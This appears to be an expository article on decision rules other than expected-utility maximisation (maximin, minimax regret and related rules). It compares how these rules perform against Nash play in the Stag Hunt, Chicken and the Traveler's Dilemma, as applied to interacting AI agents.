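# Decision rules other than expected-utility maximisation in interactions between AI agents

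## What a decision rule is and how it differs from a utility function

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what their choice will lead to. Game theory covers cases where some of that uncertainty comes from other agents' choices. Both fields describe an agent by its utility function and its decision rule, which are easily confused. The utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The decision rule is a procedure that maps the agent's options, payoffs and beliefs to a choice. Two agents with the same utility function can act differently if one picks the option with the best average payoff and the other picks the option with the best worst case.

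The standard decision rule is expected-utility maximisation, under which an agent chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, given one probability distribution. AI researchers adopted it from economics as their model of a rational agent, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) describes. Other decision rules are also decades old. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about worst-case play in 1928, and Jürg Niehans (1948) and Leonard Savage (1951) independently proposed that agents should minimise regret. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared the competing rules axiom by axiom.

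### Games, payoffs and beliefs

A game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are utilities, so they already include whatever the player cares about. A player can pick one action (a pure strategy) or randomise over several (a mixed strategy). A belief is a probability distribution over what the other players will do.

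Three two-player games do most of the work in what follows. Each is symmetric, so one player's payoffs are enough to describe it.

| Game | Own action | Payoff if the other cooperates / hunts stag / swerves | Payoff if the other defects / hunts hare / goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| | Defect | 3 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | Stag | 10 | 0 |
| | Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | Swerve | 3 | 2 |
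| | Straight | 4 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores exactly one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, whereas they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

The other two games have no dominated action. In Stag Hunt, catching a stag takes two hunters, but either can catch a hare alone, so hunting stag is better only if the partner does too. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing.

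A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has two in pure strategies, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other doesn't. An equilibrium is a property of a whole set of strategies, not a procedure that a single agent could follow, so a hunter in the Stag Hunt could not use it to choose between stag and hare. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, point out that the concept assumes each player knows the other's strategy, which is implausible when strangers meet only once. A best responder, an agent that picks the action with the highest payoff against what the other player actually does, relies on the same knowledge.

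In the Traveler's Dilemma, a larger game, an airline has damaged two identical pieces of luggage, and each owner separately claims a whole number of dollars between 2 and 100. If the claims match, the airline pays both owners that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, but the lower claimant also receives a bonus and the higher claimant loses the same amount. With a bonus of 2 dollars, claims of 99 and 100 pay 101 and 97. Each owner therefore gains by undercutting the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. The economist Kaushik Basu devised the game in 1994 to attack a narrow view of rational behaviour. His Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma* reports that most people claim 100 or close to it, including people who have followed the reasoning down to 2.

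### Three rules applied to the same payoffs

Write *u(a, b)* for an agent's payoff when it plays *a* and the other player plays *b*, and *p(b)* for the probability it gives to *b*. The expected utility of an action is then

$$EU(a)=\sum_b p(b)\,u(a,b)$$

and the agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. Take a hunter who thinks the partner will go for stag with probability *p*. Stag has an expected utility of 10*p* and hare has 3, so the hunter should choose stag whenever *p* is above 0.3. Everything hangs on that one number. Two expected-utility maximisers with identical payoffs, one trusting and one suspicious, will go after different animals and the trusting one will come home with nothing.

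The main argument for expected-utility maximisation rests on representation theorems. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions behaves as if it maximises the expectation of some utility function. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries; it must not prefer in circles; no lottery may be infinitely better or worse than another; and mixing the same third lottery into two others must not reverse the preference between them. Savage later derived the probabilities from preferences as well. Adopting a different rule means giving up at least one such condition, and the condition about mixing is usually the most disputed.

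Maximin needs no probabilities at all. The agent chooses the strategy whose worst possible payoff is highest:

$$\max_s\,\min_b\,u(s,b)$$

where *s* may be a pure or a mixed strategy. The payoff that this strategy guarantees is the agent's security level. For the hunter, stag could bring 0 and hare always brings 3. Maximin picks hare, and the security level is 3.

Minimax regret also does without probabilities, but measures each action against what the agent could have had. Let *u\*(b)* be the best payoff available against *b*. The regret of *a* is the shortfall from that best payoff, and the agent chooses the action whose largest possible shortfall is smallest:

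$$\min_a\,\max_b\,[\,u^*(b)-u(a,b)\,]$$

A hunter who goes for stag while the partner takes hare gets 3 less than the best reply would have given, and one who takes hare while the partner goes for stag gets 7 less. If the hunter must pick a single action without randomising, minimax regret therefore picks stag, whereas maximin picks hare from the same payoffs and with the same total ignorance about the partner.

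Other rules combine these elements. An ambiguity-averse agent holds a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its expected utility under the worst distribution for that option. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, call this rule a hybrid of expected utility and maximin. It reduces to ordinary expected-utility maximisation when the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin when the set contains every possible distribution. A satisficing agent keeps an action while its payoff meets or exceeds an aspiration level and switches when it does not. It may never compare its options with one another.

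Most of these rules defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the game is useless for telling them apart. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected utility of 2*p* and defecting has 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better for every value of *p*. Defecting also has the better worst case (1 rather than 0) and the smaller maximum regret (0 rather than 1). In any game, an action that does worse than another against everything the other player might do is dominated, and it has a lower average, a lower minimum and a higher maximum regret. Every rule that avoids dominated actions therefore defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two agents cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, either they value something other than the listed payoffs, or their rule permits dominated actions, as a satisficer's does and as one version of expected utility described below does.

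### Where the utilities end and the rule begins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the rivals of expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), splits the standard theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm" that combines them. Changing the utility function changes what an agent wants, and changing the probability function changes what it believes. Changing the decision rule, in the strict sense, changes how the agent combines the two. Chu and Halpern make the same point mathematically by defining a decision rule as a function that takes a set of tastes, and beliefs where the rule requires them, and returns a preference ordering over the available acts.

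We can't infer what an agent wants from the fact that it maximises expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the rule as "compatible with any ranking of final outcomes". An agent can also change its behaviour while following the same rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns utility 5 to carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

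It is hard to infer an agent's decision rule from its behaviour, because different rules can produce the same behaviour if the agent's values are also unknown. In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) proved that a policy, meaning a map from what an agent knows to what it does, has a maximin representation exactly when it has a minimax-regret representation. An agent that seems to guard against the worst case under one assignment of values therefore seems to minimise regret under another. In one of their examples, Alex likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind, yet eats an unmarked bar whenever it might be Swiss. This looks optimistic, but it also fits maximin if the worst outcome for Alex is leaving a Swiss bar uneaten.

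An agent's choices identify its decision rule only if its utilities are already known. In theory and simulation, the modeller sets the utilities, but those of a trained AI system are hard to establish. A payoff table in a prompt fixes the points on offer, but the experimenter must still assume that the system values only those points.

### Changes that only look like a new rule

Caution about money is the behaviour most often mistaken for a departure from expected-utility maximisation. An agent that prefers a sure 50 dollars to a coin flip for 100 may still be maximising expected utility, with a concave utility function on which each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2022 entry compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of none or two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, so that cup is worth nothing to them, and expected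 utility can represent their preference. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but puts great weight on not ending up with none. This is an attitude to risk itself, and representing it faithfully takes a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight beyond their probability. The payoffs in the games above are utilities, so they already include any concavity, and diminishing returns to meat cannot explain why an agent avoids stag when it believes *p* is 0.5.

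Rivalry can also look like a different decision rule. Suppose a player cares about the gap between its own payoff and the other player's. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) sets this case aside because subtracting the opponent's payoff makes any two-player game zero-sum by changing the preferences. In the Stag Hunt, a lone stag hunter then gets −3, a lone hare hunter gets +3, and matching choices give 0. Hare is now better whatever the other player does, so a rival who maximises expected utility hunts hare whatever it believes. A maximin agent that is indifferent to the other player's payoff also hunts hare, and an observer could not tell the two apart from one round. Generosity raises the same problem in reverse. An agent that maximises the sum of both payoffs, one of the types simulated in *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke,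 2015), cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating gives a sum of 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 3 rather than 2 if the other defects. Since cooperating is better for this agent in both cases, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma under its utilities.

What about regret? Here the answer depends on whether the agent averages its regrets or looks at the largest. Averaging gives nothing new:

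$$\sum_b p(b)\,[u^*(b)-u(a,b)]=\sum_b p(b)\,u^*(b)-\sum_b p(b)\,u(a,b)$$

$$=\text{constant}-EU(a)$$

The constant does not depend on the agent's own action, so any action that minimises expected regret also maximises expected utility. Galeazzi and Franke note that this holds for any probabilistic belief. At *p* = 0.5, stag beats hare by 2 on either measure (5 against 3 in utility, 1.5 against 3.5 in regret). Regret leads to different choices only when the agent minimises maximum regret instead of expected regret.

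It is debatable whether even minimax regret is a separate rule. Hargreaves Heap and Seven treat it much like rivalry, as a transformation of the payoffs followed by worst-case play. The better reason to count it as a rule is that the regret attached to an outcome depends on which other actions were available. Adding an option can therefore change that regret even if the agent's preferences over outcomes stay the same.

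Minimax regret is also easy to confuse with no-regret learning. A no-regret learner is an agent in repeated play whose average shortfall from the best single fixed action in hindsight goes to zero. It learns from past rounds and may do badly in any one round. Minimax regret applies to a single choice with no history, and limits how badly that choice can turn out relative to the alternatives.

Causal and evidential decision theory both calculate expected utility by multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, a predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. An open box holds a thousand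 dollars, and a closed box holds a million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because that yields a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. If utility equals dollars, the evidential calculation gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two.

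Evidential decision theory thus recommends a dominated action. The proofs above, for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for expected regret, rely on the assumption that the probability of the other player's action is the same whichever action the agent considers. That assumption fails when an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and agents that know they are alike can then cooperate.

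### Why an AI agent might follow another rule

An agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent may have no good basis for assigning probabilities to what the opponent will do. Galeazzi and Franke let players be "radically uncertain", meaning that they hold no single probability distribution over the other player's actions, and suggest that a first encounter is a natural case. An agent could assign a probability of 0.5 to its partner hunting stag because it has observed a thousand hunts, or because it has no idea what the partner will do. Expected-utility maximisation treats the two cases identically. Naudé notes that the usual reply in AI, as in economics, is to start from a subjective prior and update it, but that where the prior comes from remains contentious.

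Computation is a separate constraint. Maximin requires only the agent's own payoffs, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven observe that linear programming finds a maximin strategy efficiently in any finite two-player game, while nobody knows a comparably fast general method for finding mixed Nash equilibria. In a small game, expected utility is easy to calculate once the agent has a belief about its opponent, but forming that belief can be hard if the agent has to work out what a reasoning opponent will do. Brafman and Tennenholtz add that worst-case rules are easier for a designer to specify, because an expert can rank outcomes without supplying probabilities. Some agents will maximise expected utility only approximately. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) models a bounded AI system as one that reliably rejects an option only if another beats it by more than some margin. With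 a margin of 1, a hunter who puts *p* at 0.35 could choose either option, since stag is ahead by only half a point.

A developer can program a planner to maximise expected utility, but a language model's habits of choice come from the text it learned to predict and the behaviour that later training rewarded. If that behaviour was cautious, fair-minded or typical of what people write about such games, the model may act the same way, though perhaps not in every game.

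## Playing for the best worst case

A maximin player chooses as if its opponent will learn its strategy and then do whatever hurts it most. It need not believe this will happen. Choosing this way gives it a guarantee, called its security level, that holds whether the opponent is hostile, careless or has crashed. However, it may be too cautious with opponents that mean no harm.

### Finding the strategy

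An agent can find its maximin strategy with a linear programme, a search for the largest value of one quantity under constraints that contain no products or powers of the unknowns. Let *s(a)* be the probability with which the agent plays *a*, and let *v* be the payoff it can count on. The agent solves

$$\max_{s,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a s(a)\,u(a,b)\ge v\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_a s(a)=1,\qquad s(a)\ge 0$$

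There is one inequality for each of the other player's actions. Mixed strategies require no extra inequalities, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its actions, and an average is never below its lowest term.

In the Stag Hunt, maximin picks hare. Randomising cannot raise the guaranteed payoff, because a hunter who goes for stag with probability *s* gets only 3 − 3*s* if the partner hunts hare. Two maximin hunters therefore get 3 each, although they would get 10 each if both hunted stag. Both hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, but it is the worse of the two pure-strategy equilibria. A best responder who meets a maximin hunter also hunts hare.

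In Chicken, a driver who swerves with probability *s* gets 4 − *s* on average if the other swerves and 2*s* if the other goes straight. Since 2*s* is always lower, the maximin driver swerves for certain, which guarantees a payoff of at least 2, the driver's security level. Two maximin drivers get 3 each, but this isn't an equilibrium because either could get 4 by going straight. Chicken has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then yields 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 8/3, and going straight yields 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, so neither driver can gain by changing. In this mixed equilibrium, the drivers crash one time in nine and average 8/3 each, less than the 3 that two maximin drivers get.

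The problem arises when only one driver is cautious. A best responder drives straight at a maximin player and gets 4, while the maximin player gets 2. The maximin player still receives the guaranteed payoff, and swerving is the best reply to a car coming straight on. Even a driver who plays the mixed equilibrium strategy does better than the maximin driver, averaging 10/3 to the maximin driver's 8/3.

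*Safe Equilibrium*, a paper from a workshop on multi-agent security, calls maximin play "exceedingly conservative" and proposes a compromise in which the agent assumes that its opponent behaves rationally with some specified probability and arbitrarily otherwise. A hunter who expects a rational partner to hunt stag would then hunt stag too whenever that probability is above 0.3, even while assuming the worst of a partner who isn't rational. Ambiguity aversion softens maximin differently, by taking the worst case over a limited set of beliefs.

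Maximin can also fail to produce a choice. In *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, Nehama (2016) describes two people who want to meet at one of four places along a street, but neither knows which places the other prefers. If one person might go to either end but nowhere in between, the other could miss them at any of the four places, so every place has the same worst outcome. A maximin player who must name one place is then indifferent among all four, including the middle two, where a meeting is impossible. Nehama proposes breaking such ties by comparing the best outcomes, which rules out the middle.

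### Games in which the guarantee costs nothing

How much does an agent give up for its guarantee? In some games it gives up nothing, because a Nash equilibrium pays each player exactly its security level. The economist John Harsanyi called such games unprofitable. Hargreaves Heap and Seven take this example from Harsanyi, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
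|---|---|---|
| Row plays x | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays y | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, Row plays x with probability 4/5 and Column plays x with probability 1/2. Row averages 1.5 and Column 1.6. But each can guarantee the same average whatever the other does, Row by playing x with probability 1/4 and Column by playing x with probability 2/5. Row's equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee 1.5, since Row would average only 0.4 if Column switched to always playing y. Column would lose nothing by switching, because x and y give it the same average against that strategy.

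In *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (1966), Harsanyi set out to give every class of game a determinate solution, and defended maximin as the rational choice in unprofitable games. Robert Aumann wrote of these games in 1985 that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". But the two maximin strategies are not best responses to each other. If Row were sure that Column would play maximin, Row could average 1.6 instead of 1.5 by playing y, and would have no reason not to.

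Experiments have not settled whether people play maximin or Nash equilibrium strategies in unprofitable games. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two such games and found that neither strategy accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, had people play against a computer that used its equilibrium strategy. In their unprofitable game, more people's play fitted the maximin strategy than the equilibrium one. Those people gave up no expected payoff, though, because a maximin strategy in an unprofitable game is always a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

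Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, applied Aumann's argument to the design of AI agents. Other agents may malfunction or reason badly, and an equilibrium strategy can then yield very little. Tennenholtz proved that in any 2×2 game without dominated actions or ties, a player whose maximin strategy is mixed can guarantee itself the expected payoff it would get in some Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents each send a message over one of two network lines. A message alone on the fast line is worth 1, a message alone on the slow line is worth 0.8, and sharing a line halves the value. In the mixed equilibrium each agent takes the fast line with probability 2/3, whereas a maximin agent takes it with probability 4/9. The equilibrium strategy averages 2/3 if the other agent also plays it, while the maximin strategy averages 2/3 whatever the other agent does. Both agents would earn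 more in a pure equilibrium, with one on each line (1 and 0.8), but they would have to agree on who gets the fast line.

Tennenholtz found a strategy that guarantees about 8/9 of an equilibrium payoff when there are many agents and the slow line is at least half as good as the fast one. When the maximin strategy is pure, the guaranteed payoff can be lower than the equilibrium payoff, even in a 2×2 game. In one of Tennenholtz's examples, a player can guarantee 50, while the only equilibrium gives that player 52.

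### When two maximin players beat two Nash players

A guarantee is only a floor. What a maximin player actually receives depends on its opponent, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask how this compares with what a Nash player receives, meaning an agent that plays its part of a Nash equilibrium. Their main example is a symmetric game with these payoffs:

| Own action | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
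|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players use x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and they average 5.75. A maximin player avoids x, which pays nothing against z, and plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. This mix pays 5.5 against x or z and 6.5 against y, so it guarantees 5.5. Two maximin players average more than that, 6.125 each (5/8 × 6.5 + 3/8 × 5.5), because they both often play y.

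In another of their games the numbers are only ranks, from 1 for a player's worst outcome to 9 for its best, and players cannot randomise:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y | Column plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays x | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
| Row plays y | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Row plays z | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

The worst outcome is 1 for x, 3 for y and 4 for z, so two maximin players both choose z and get 6 each. In the only pure equilibrium, both play y and get 5 each. A best responder that meets a maximin player expects z and replies with x. It gets 7 instead of 6, but the maximin player gets 8, so unlike in Chicken, the agent that adapts gets less than the agent that doesn't.

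That result depends on the particular game. In the game with numerical payoffs, a best responder plays y against a maximin player and averages 7.625, while the maximin player averages 6.5. The result also depends on the ban on randomising. If the ranks were utilities and players could mix, the ranked game would have another equilibrium, in which each plays x with probability 1/8 and z with probability 7/8. Each player would get 6.25 there, more than the 6 each gets when both play z.

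Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare the two rules using four conditions. The last column applies these conditions to Chicken, where the Nash player uses the mixed equilibrium strategy.

| Condition | Numerical game | Ranked game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two maximin players each get more than two Nash players | Yes, 6.125 > 5.75 | Yes, 6 > 5 | Yes, 3 > 8/3 |
| (b) When the rules meet, the maximin player gets at least as much as the Nash player | Yes, 5.75 > 5.625 | Yes, 4 > 3 | No, 8/3 < 10/3 |
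| (c) Against a maximin player, another maximin player gets more than a Nash player would | Yes, 6.125 > 5.625 | Yes, 6 > 3 | No, 3 < 10/3 |
| (d) Against a Nash player, a maximin player gets the same as another Nash player would | Yes, both 5.75 | No, 4 < 5 | Yes, both 8/3 |

### Why it takes a third action

When both players in a 2×2 game use maximin, at least one of them does no better than in some equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, maximin leads both drivers to swerve. Both then do better than in the mixed equilibrium, but each pure equilibrium gives one driver a payoff of 4, which is more than that driver gets when both swerve.

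The proof by Hargreaves Heap and Seven starts from the fact that every equilibrium gives each player at least its security level, since otherwise that player would switch to maximin. Mutual maximin can therefore beat every equilibrium only if it gives both players more than their security levels. So each player must have a helpful action, which lifts a maximin opponent above its security level, and an unhelpful one, which holds the opponent exactly at that level. When the opponent plays its unhelpful action, a player's own helpful action must give that player at least as high a payoff as its unhelpful one. Otherwise, the player could raise its guaranteed payoff by using the helpful action a little less.

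If both players are helpful and neither wants to switch, the outcome is an equilibrium that gives both at least as much as mutual maximin does. If one wants to switch, the other is content to stay helpful, so the outcome after the switch is an equilibrium that gives the switcher at least as much as mutual maximin does. In either case, some equilibrium gives at least one player at least as much as mutual maximin does.

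Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that mutual maximin can beat every Nash equilibrium for both players exactly when each player has at least two actions and at least one of them has three or more. This ranking can survive small changes to the payoffs. The opposite ranking, in which a Nash equilibrium is better for both players than mutual maximin, is just as robust and needs only two actions each.

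Whether two maximin players earn more than two Nash players can depend on payoffs that don't affect anyone's incentives. A bonus that depends only on what the other player does doesn't change an agent's best responses, so it doesn't change the equilibria either. Hargreaves Heap and Seven adjust the numerical game in this way so that z is the maximin choice, with a guaranteed payoff of 4. Two maximin players then get 6 each, while two Nash players average 5.25. A second adjustment adds 1 to a player's payoffs when the other plays y and subtracts 1 when the other plays z. Both kinds of agent behave as before, and z still guarantees 4, but two maximin players now get only 5 each, less than the Nash players' unchanged average of 5.25.

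### How often maximin comes out ahead

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric 3×3 games with ranked payoffs, using pure strategies only. They compared maximin with equilibrium play in the third of these games that have exactly one pure equilibrium. In 72.72 per cent of those, two maximin players reach the equilibrium. Both players do better under mutual maximin than at the equilibrium in 3.86 per cent, and both do worse in 23.42 per cent.

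They conclude that neither rule is superior on balance, but in their counts the Nash equilibrium wins about six times as often as maximin. The counts support only the narrower claim that neither rule always wins. Their other argument for parity is that the games favouring maximin and the games favouring Nash form infinite sets of the same size. This is weak support, because the numbers between 0 and 1 also form a set of the same size as the numbers between 0 and 1,000, a range a thousand times as long. Maximin's clear advantage is its guaranteed payoff, which is never lower than the equilibrium strategy's and is higher in 27.28 per cent of the games with one pure equilibrium.

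Nash play is harder to evaluate in games with several equilibria, because the players also have to settle on the same one. In a 5×5 game that Hargreaves Heap and Seven constructed, maximin guarantees each player 2. One of the game's two equilibria pays the players 4 and 2, the other pays them 3 and 5, and players who aim for different equilibria get nothing. If each player picks an equilibrium at random, they average 1.75 each, less than the 2 that maximin guarantees.

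Caution can also help players by limiting the harm they do to each other. In one of their economic models, two players each divide an endowment between production and arms, and a player who spends more on arms gets a larger share of their combined output. Nash players spend half their endowments on arms and end up with half an endowment each. A maximin player prepares for an opponent who spends everything on arms. Such an opponent produces nothing, which leaves little output to fight over, so the maximin player spends only about 41 per cent on arms. Two maximin players end up with about 59 per cent of an endowment each.

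### Holding the other player down

Maximin is easy to confuse with minimax, and the two coincide in zero-sum games. A minimax player chooses the strategy that minimises the other player's best attainable payoff. It must therefore know the other player's payoffs, whereas a maximin player needs to know only its own. In Chicken, the minimax strategy is to drive straight, since the other driver can then get no more than 2, so two minimax drivers crash.

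Von Neumann's 1928 theorem implies that the lowest cap a player can impose on its opponent's payoff equals the opponent's security level. Every Nash equilibrium pays the opponent at least that much. Anyone who faces a minimax player therefore gets no more than they would in any equilibrium, so if either player uses minimax, the two can't both do better than in an equilibrium. In the numerical game, two minimax players get 4.5 each. Against a Nash player, a minimax player gets 5.75 and its opponent gets 4.5. The minimax player would also have got 5.75 by playing Nash, so using minimax lowered its opponent's payoff without raising its own.

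In Harsanyi's 2×2 game, the equilibrium strategies are minimax strategies. Each limits the other player to its security level, so they are odd choices for players who care only about their own payoffs.

### Whether maximin players would die out

The economists Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) argued that competition weeds out firms that do not act as if they maximise profit. By the same reasoning, agents that follow worst-case rules like maximin should disappear as they lose ground to agents that play their equilibrium strategies.

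Hargreaves Heap and Seven reply with the four conditions. If maximin players and Nash players meet their own kind equally often, (a) and (b) ensure that maximin players have the higher average payoff. Condition (c) stops a few Nash players from spreading through a population of maximin players. If (d) also holds, a few maximin players can spread through a population of Nash players, because they do as well against Nash players as Nash players do, and better when they meet each other. All four conditions hold in the numerical game. If agents there meet at random and a share *m* of them play maximin, the maximin players' average payoff is 0.5*m* higher than the Nash players', so their share grows from any starting level. In the ranked game (d) fails, and once either rule is established, a few players following the other cannot spread.

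These results assume a population with only two rules. In the numerical game, a newcomer that always plays y gets 7.625 against maximin players, who get 6.125 against each other, so it spreads. In the ranked game, players of x can spread among players of z, because they get 7 against z while players of z get 6 against each other. Hargreaves Heap and Seven answer that the maximin players are not harmed, because each gets 8 when it meets a player of x. This fairly answers the charge that maximin damages an agent's interests, but it doesn't show that the rule keeps its share of the population. If the ranks were utilities, maximin would keep most of its share, because players of x do so badly against each other that they would level off at one in eight of the population.

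The reply is weaker for firms, which were Friedman's own example. In another model that Hargreaves Heap and Seven analyse, two firms with limited capacity choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 20 minus total output, each unit costs 8 to make, and neither firm can make more than 6 units. Two Nash firms make 4 units each and earn 16 each. A maximin firm plans for a rival at full capacity and makes 3 units. Two such firms earn 18 each, because together they produce what a cartel would. But when a maximin firm meets a Nash firm, it earns 15 and its rival earns 20. If investors move their money to the more profitable firm, the maximin firm shrinks, as Friedman would have predicted. With a capacity of 10 units, even two maximin firms make only 1 unit each and earn 10 each, while two Nash firms would still earn 16 each.

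## Minimising the largest possible regret in a single game

A maximin hunter gives up a possible payoff of 10 to secure a 3. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret also counts missing the stag as a loss, and compares it with the loss from coming home empty-handed. Regret here is a difference between payoffs. Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, stress that the rule follows from axioms about preferences and assumes nothing about emotion. Felt regret is harder to model. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, point out that a player who leaves a game before the other player moves may never learn what the other would have done, so the player's regret depends on its beliefs. An agent using minimax regret avoids this problem because it considers everything the other player might do and judges each of its own options by the largest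 regret that could result.

### The regret table

In the Stag Hunt, the best payoff is 10 if the partner hunts stag and 3 if the partner hunts hare. Subtracting each action's payoff from the best one in its column gives the regret table.

| Own action | Regret if the partner hunts stag | Regret if the partner hunts hare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10 − 10 = 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 |
| Hare | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 7 |

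The rule picks stag, so two hunters who follow it get 10 each. But if a hare were worth 6, the largest regret would be 6 for stag and 4 for hare, so the rule would pick hare.

An expected-utility maximiser who thought the partner equally likely to do either would make the same choice as the regret minimiser in both versions. When each player has two actions and neither is dominated, each action has regret against only one of the other player's actions, so the action with the smaller regret also has the higher average payoff at even odds. In Chicken, for example, swerving has a largest regret of 1 and going straight has 2, so a regret-minimising driver swerves, as a maximin driver does.

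Randomising changes the answer. A hunter who goes for stag with probability *s* has an expected regret of 7(1 − *s*) if the partner hunts stag and 3*s* if the partner hunts hare. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at *s* = 0.7, and the largest regret falls from 3 to 2.1. But if both hunters randomise this way, each averages

$$0.7\times0.7\times10+0.3\times3=5.8$$

instead of 10, because 42 per cent of the time one of them goes after the stag alone. Chicken has the same problem, since the regret-minimising mixture there is the mixed equilibrium strategy, and two drivers who use it get less than if both simply swerved.

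Whether an agent should count mixtures as options depends on when it measures its regret. Before the coin lands, the mixture has a largest regret of 2.1. If the coin comes up hare, the hunter's largest possible regret rises to 7. A designer who tells an agent to minimise regret must specify whether to measure it before or after the coin lands.

### Two rounds of regret in the Traveler's Dilemma

Halpern and Pass apply the rule to the Traveler's Dilemma, in which the lower claimant receives a bonus of *p* and the higher claimant pays a penalty of *p*. Suppose a traveller claims *m*. If the other claims a larger amount *n*, the best reply would have been *n* − 1, so the traveller's regret is *n* − 1 − *m*. This regret is largest, at 99 − *m*, when the other claims 100. If the other claims a smaller amount *n*, the traveller gets *n* − *p* but would have got *n* − 1 + *p* by undercutting the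 other by a dollar. The regret is then 2*p* − 1, however far apart the claims are.

So claiming more reduces the first kind of regret without increasing the second. Every claim from 100 − 2*p* to 100 has a largest regret of 2*p* − 1, and every lower claim has a larger one. If the bonus *p* is 2 dollars, the claims from 96 to 100 all have a largest regret of 3 dollars.

Halpern and Pass break the tie with iterated regret minimisation, which applies the rule again to the remaining claims. The lowest of these, 100 − 2*p*, still falls short by 2*p* − 1 if the other player claims 100. The next claim, 101 − 2*p*, falls short by at most 2*p* − 2, because only one remaining claim can undercut it. All higher claims can still fall short by 2*p* − 1. The second round therefore leaves only 101 − 2*p*, which is 97 when the bonus is 2.

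These formulas hold for bonuses up to 48. Halpern and Pass say that the regret-minimising claim falls to 2 once the bonus is 50, but a claim of 3 has a lower maximum regret than a claim of 2 (96 rather than 97) until the bonus reaches 97. The Nash equilibrium stays at 2 for any bonus above 1.

Letting players randomise between claims makes the prediction less precise here too. Halpern and Pass found mixtures of claims whose largest regret is below 3, though no mixture gets it below 2.9. They did not calculate the best mixture, but it puts a probability of at most a third on claims of 90 or less.

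### What people claim

For *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (2005), Becker, Carter and Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit a strategy and their beliefs about the other entrants. The bonus was $2. Of the 51 entrants, 45 submitted a single claim, and Halpern and Pass report that 33 of those claimed 95 or more. Only three claimed 2. When each entry played all the others, a claim of 97 earned the most, averaging $85.09, and a claim of 2 earned the least, averaging $3.92. About a fifth of entrants claimed 100, although 99 never pays less than 100 and sometimes pays more.

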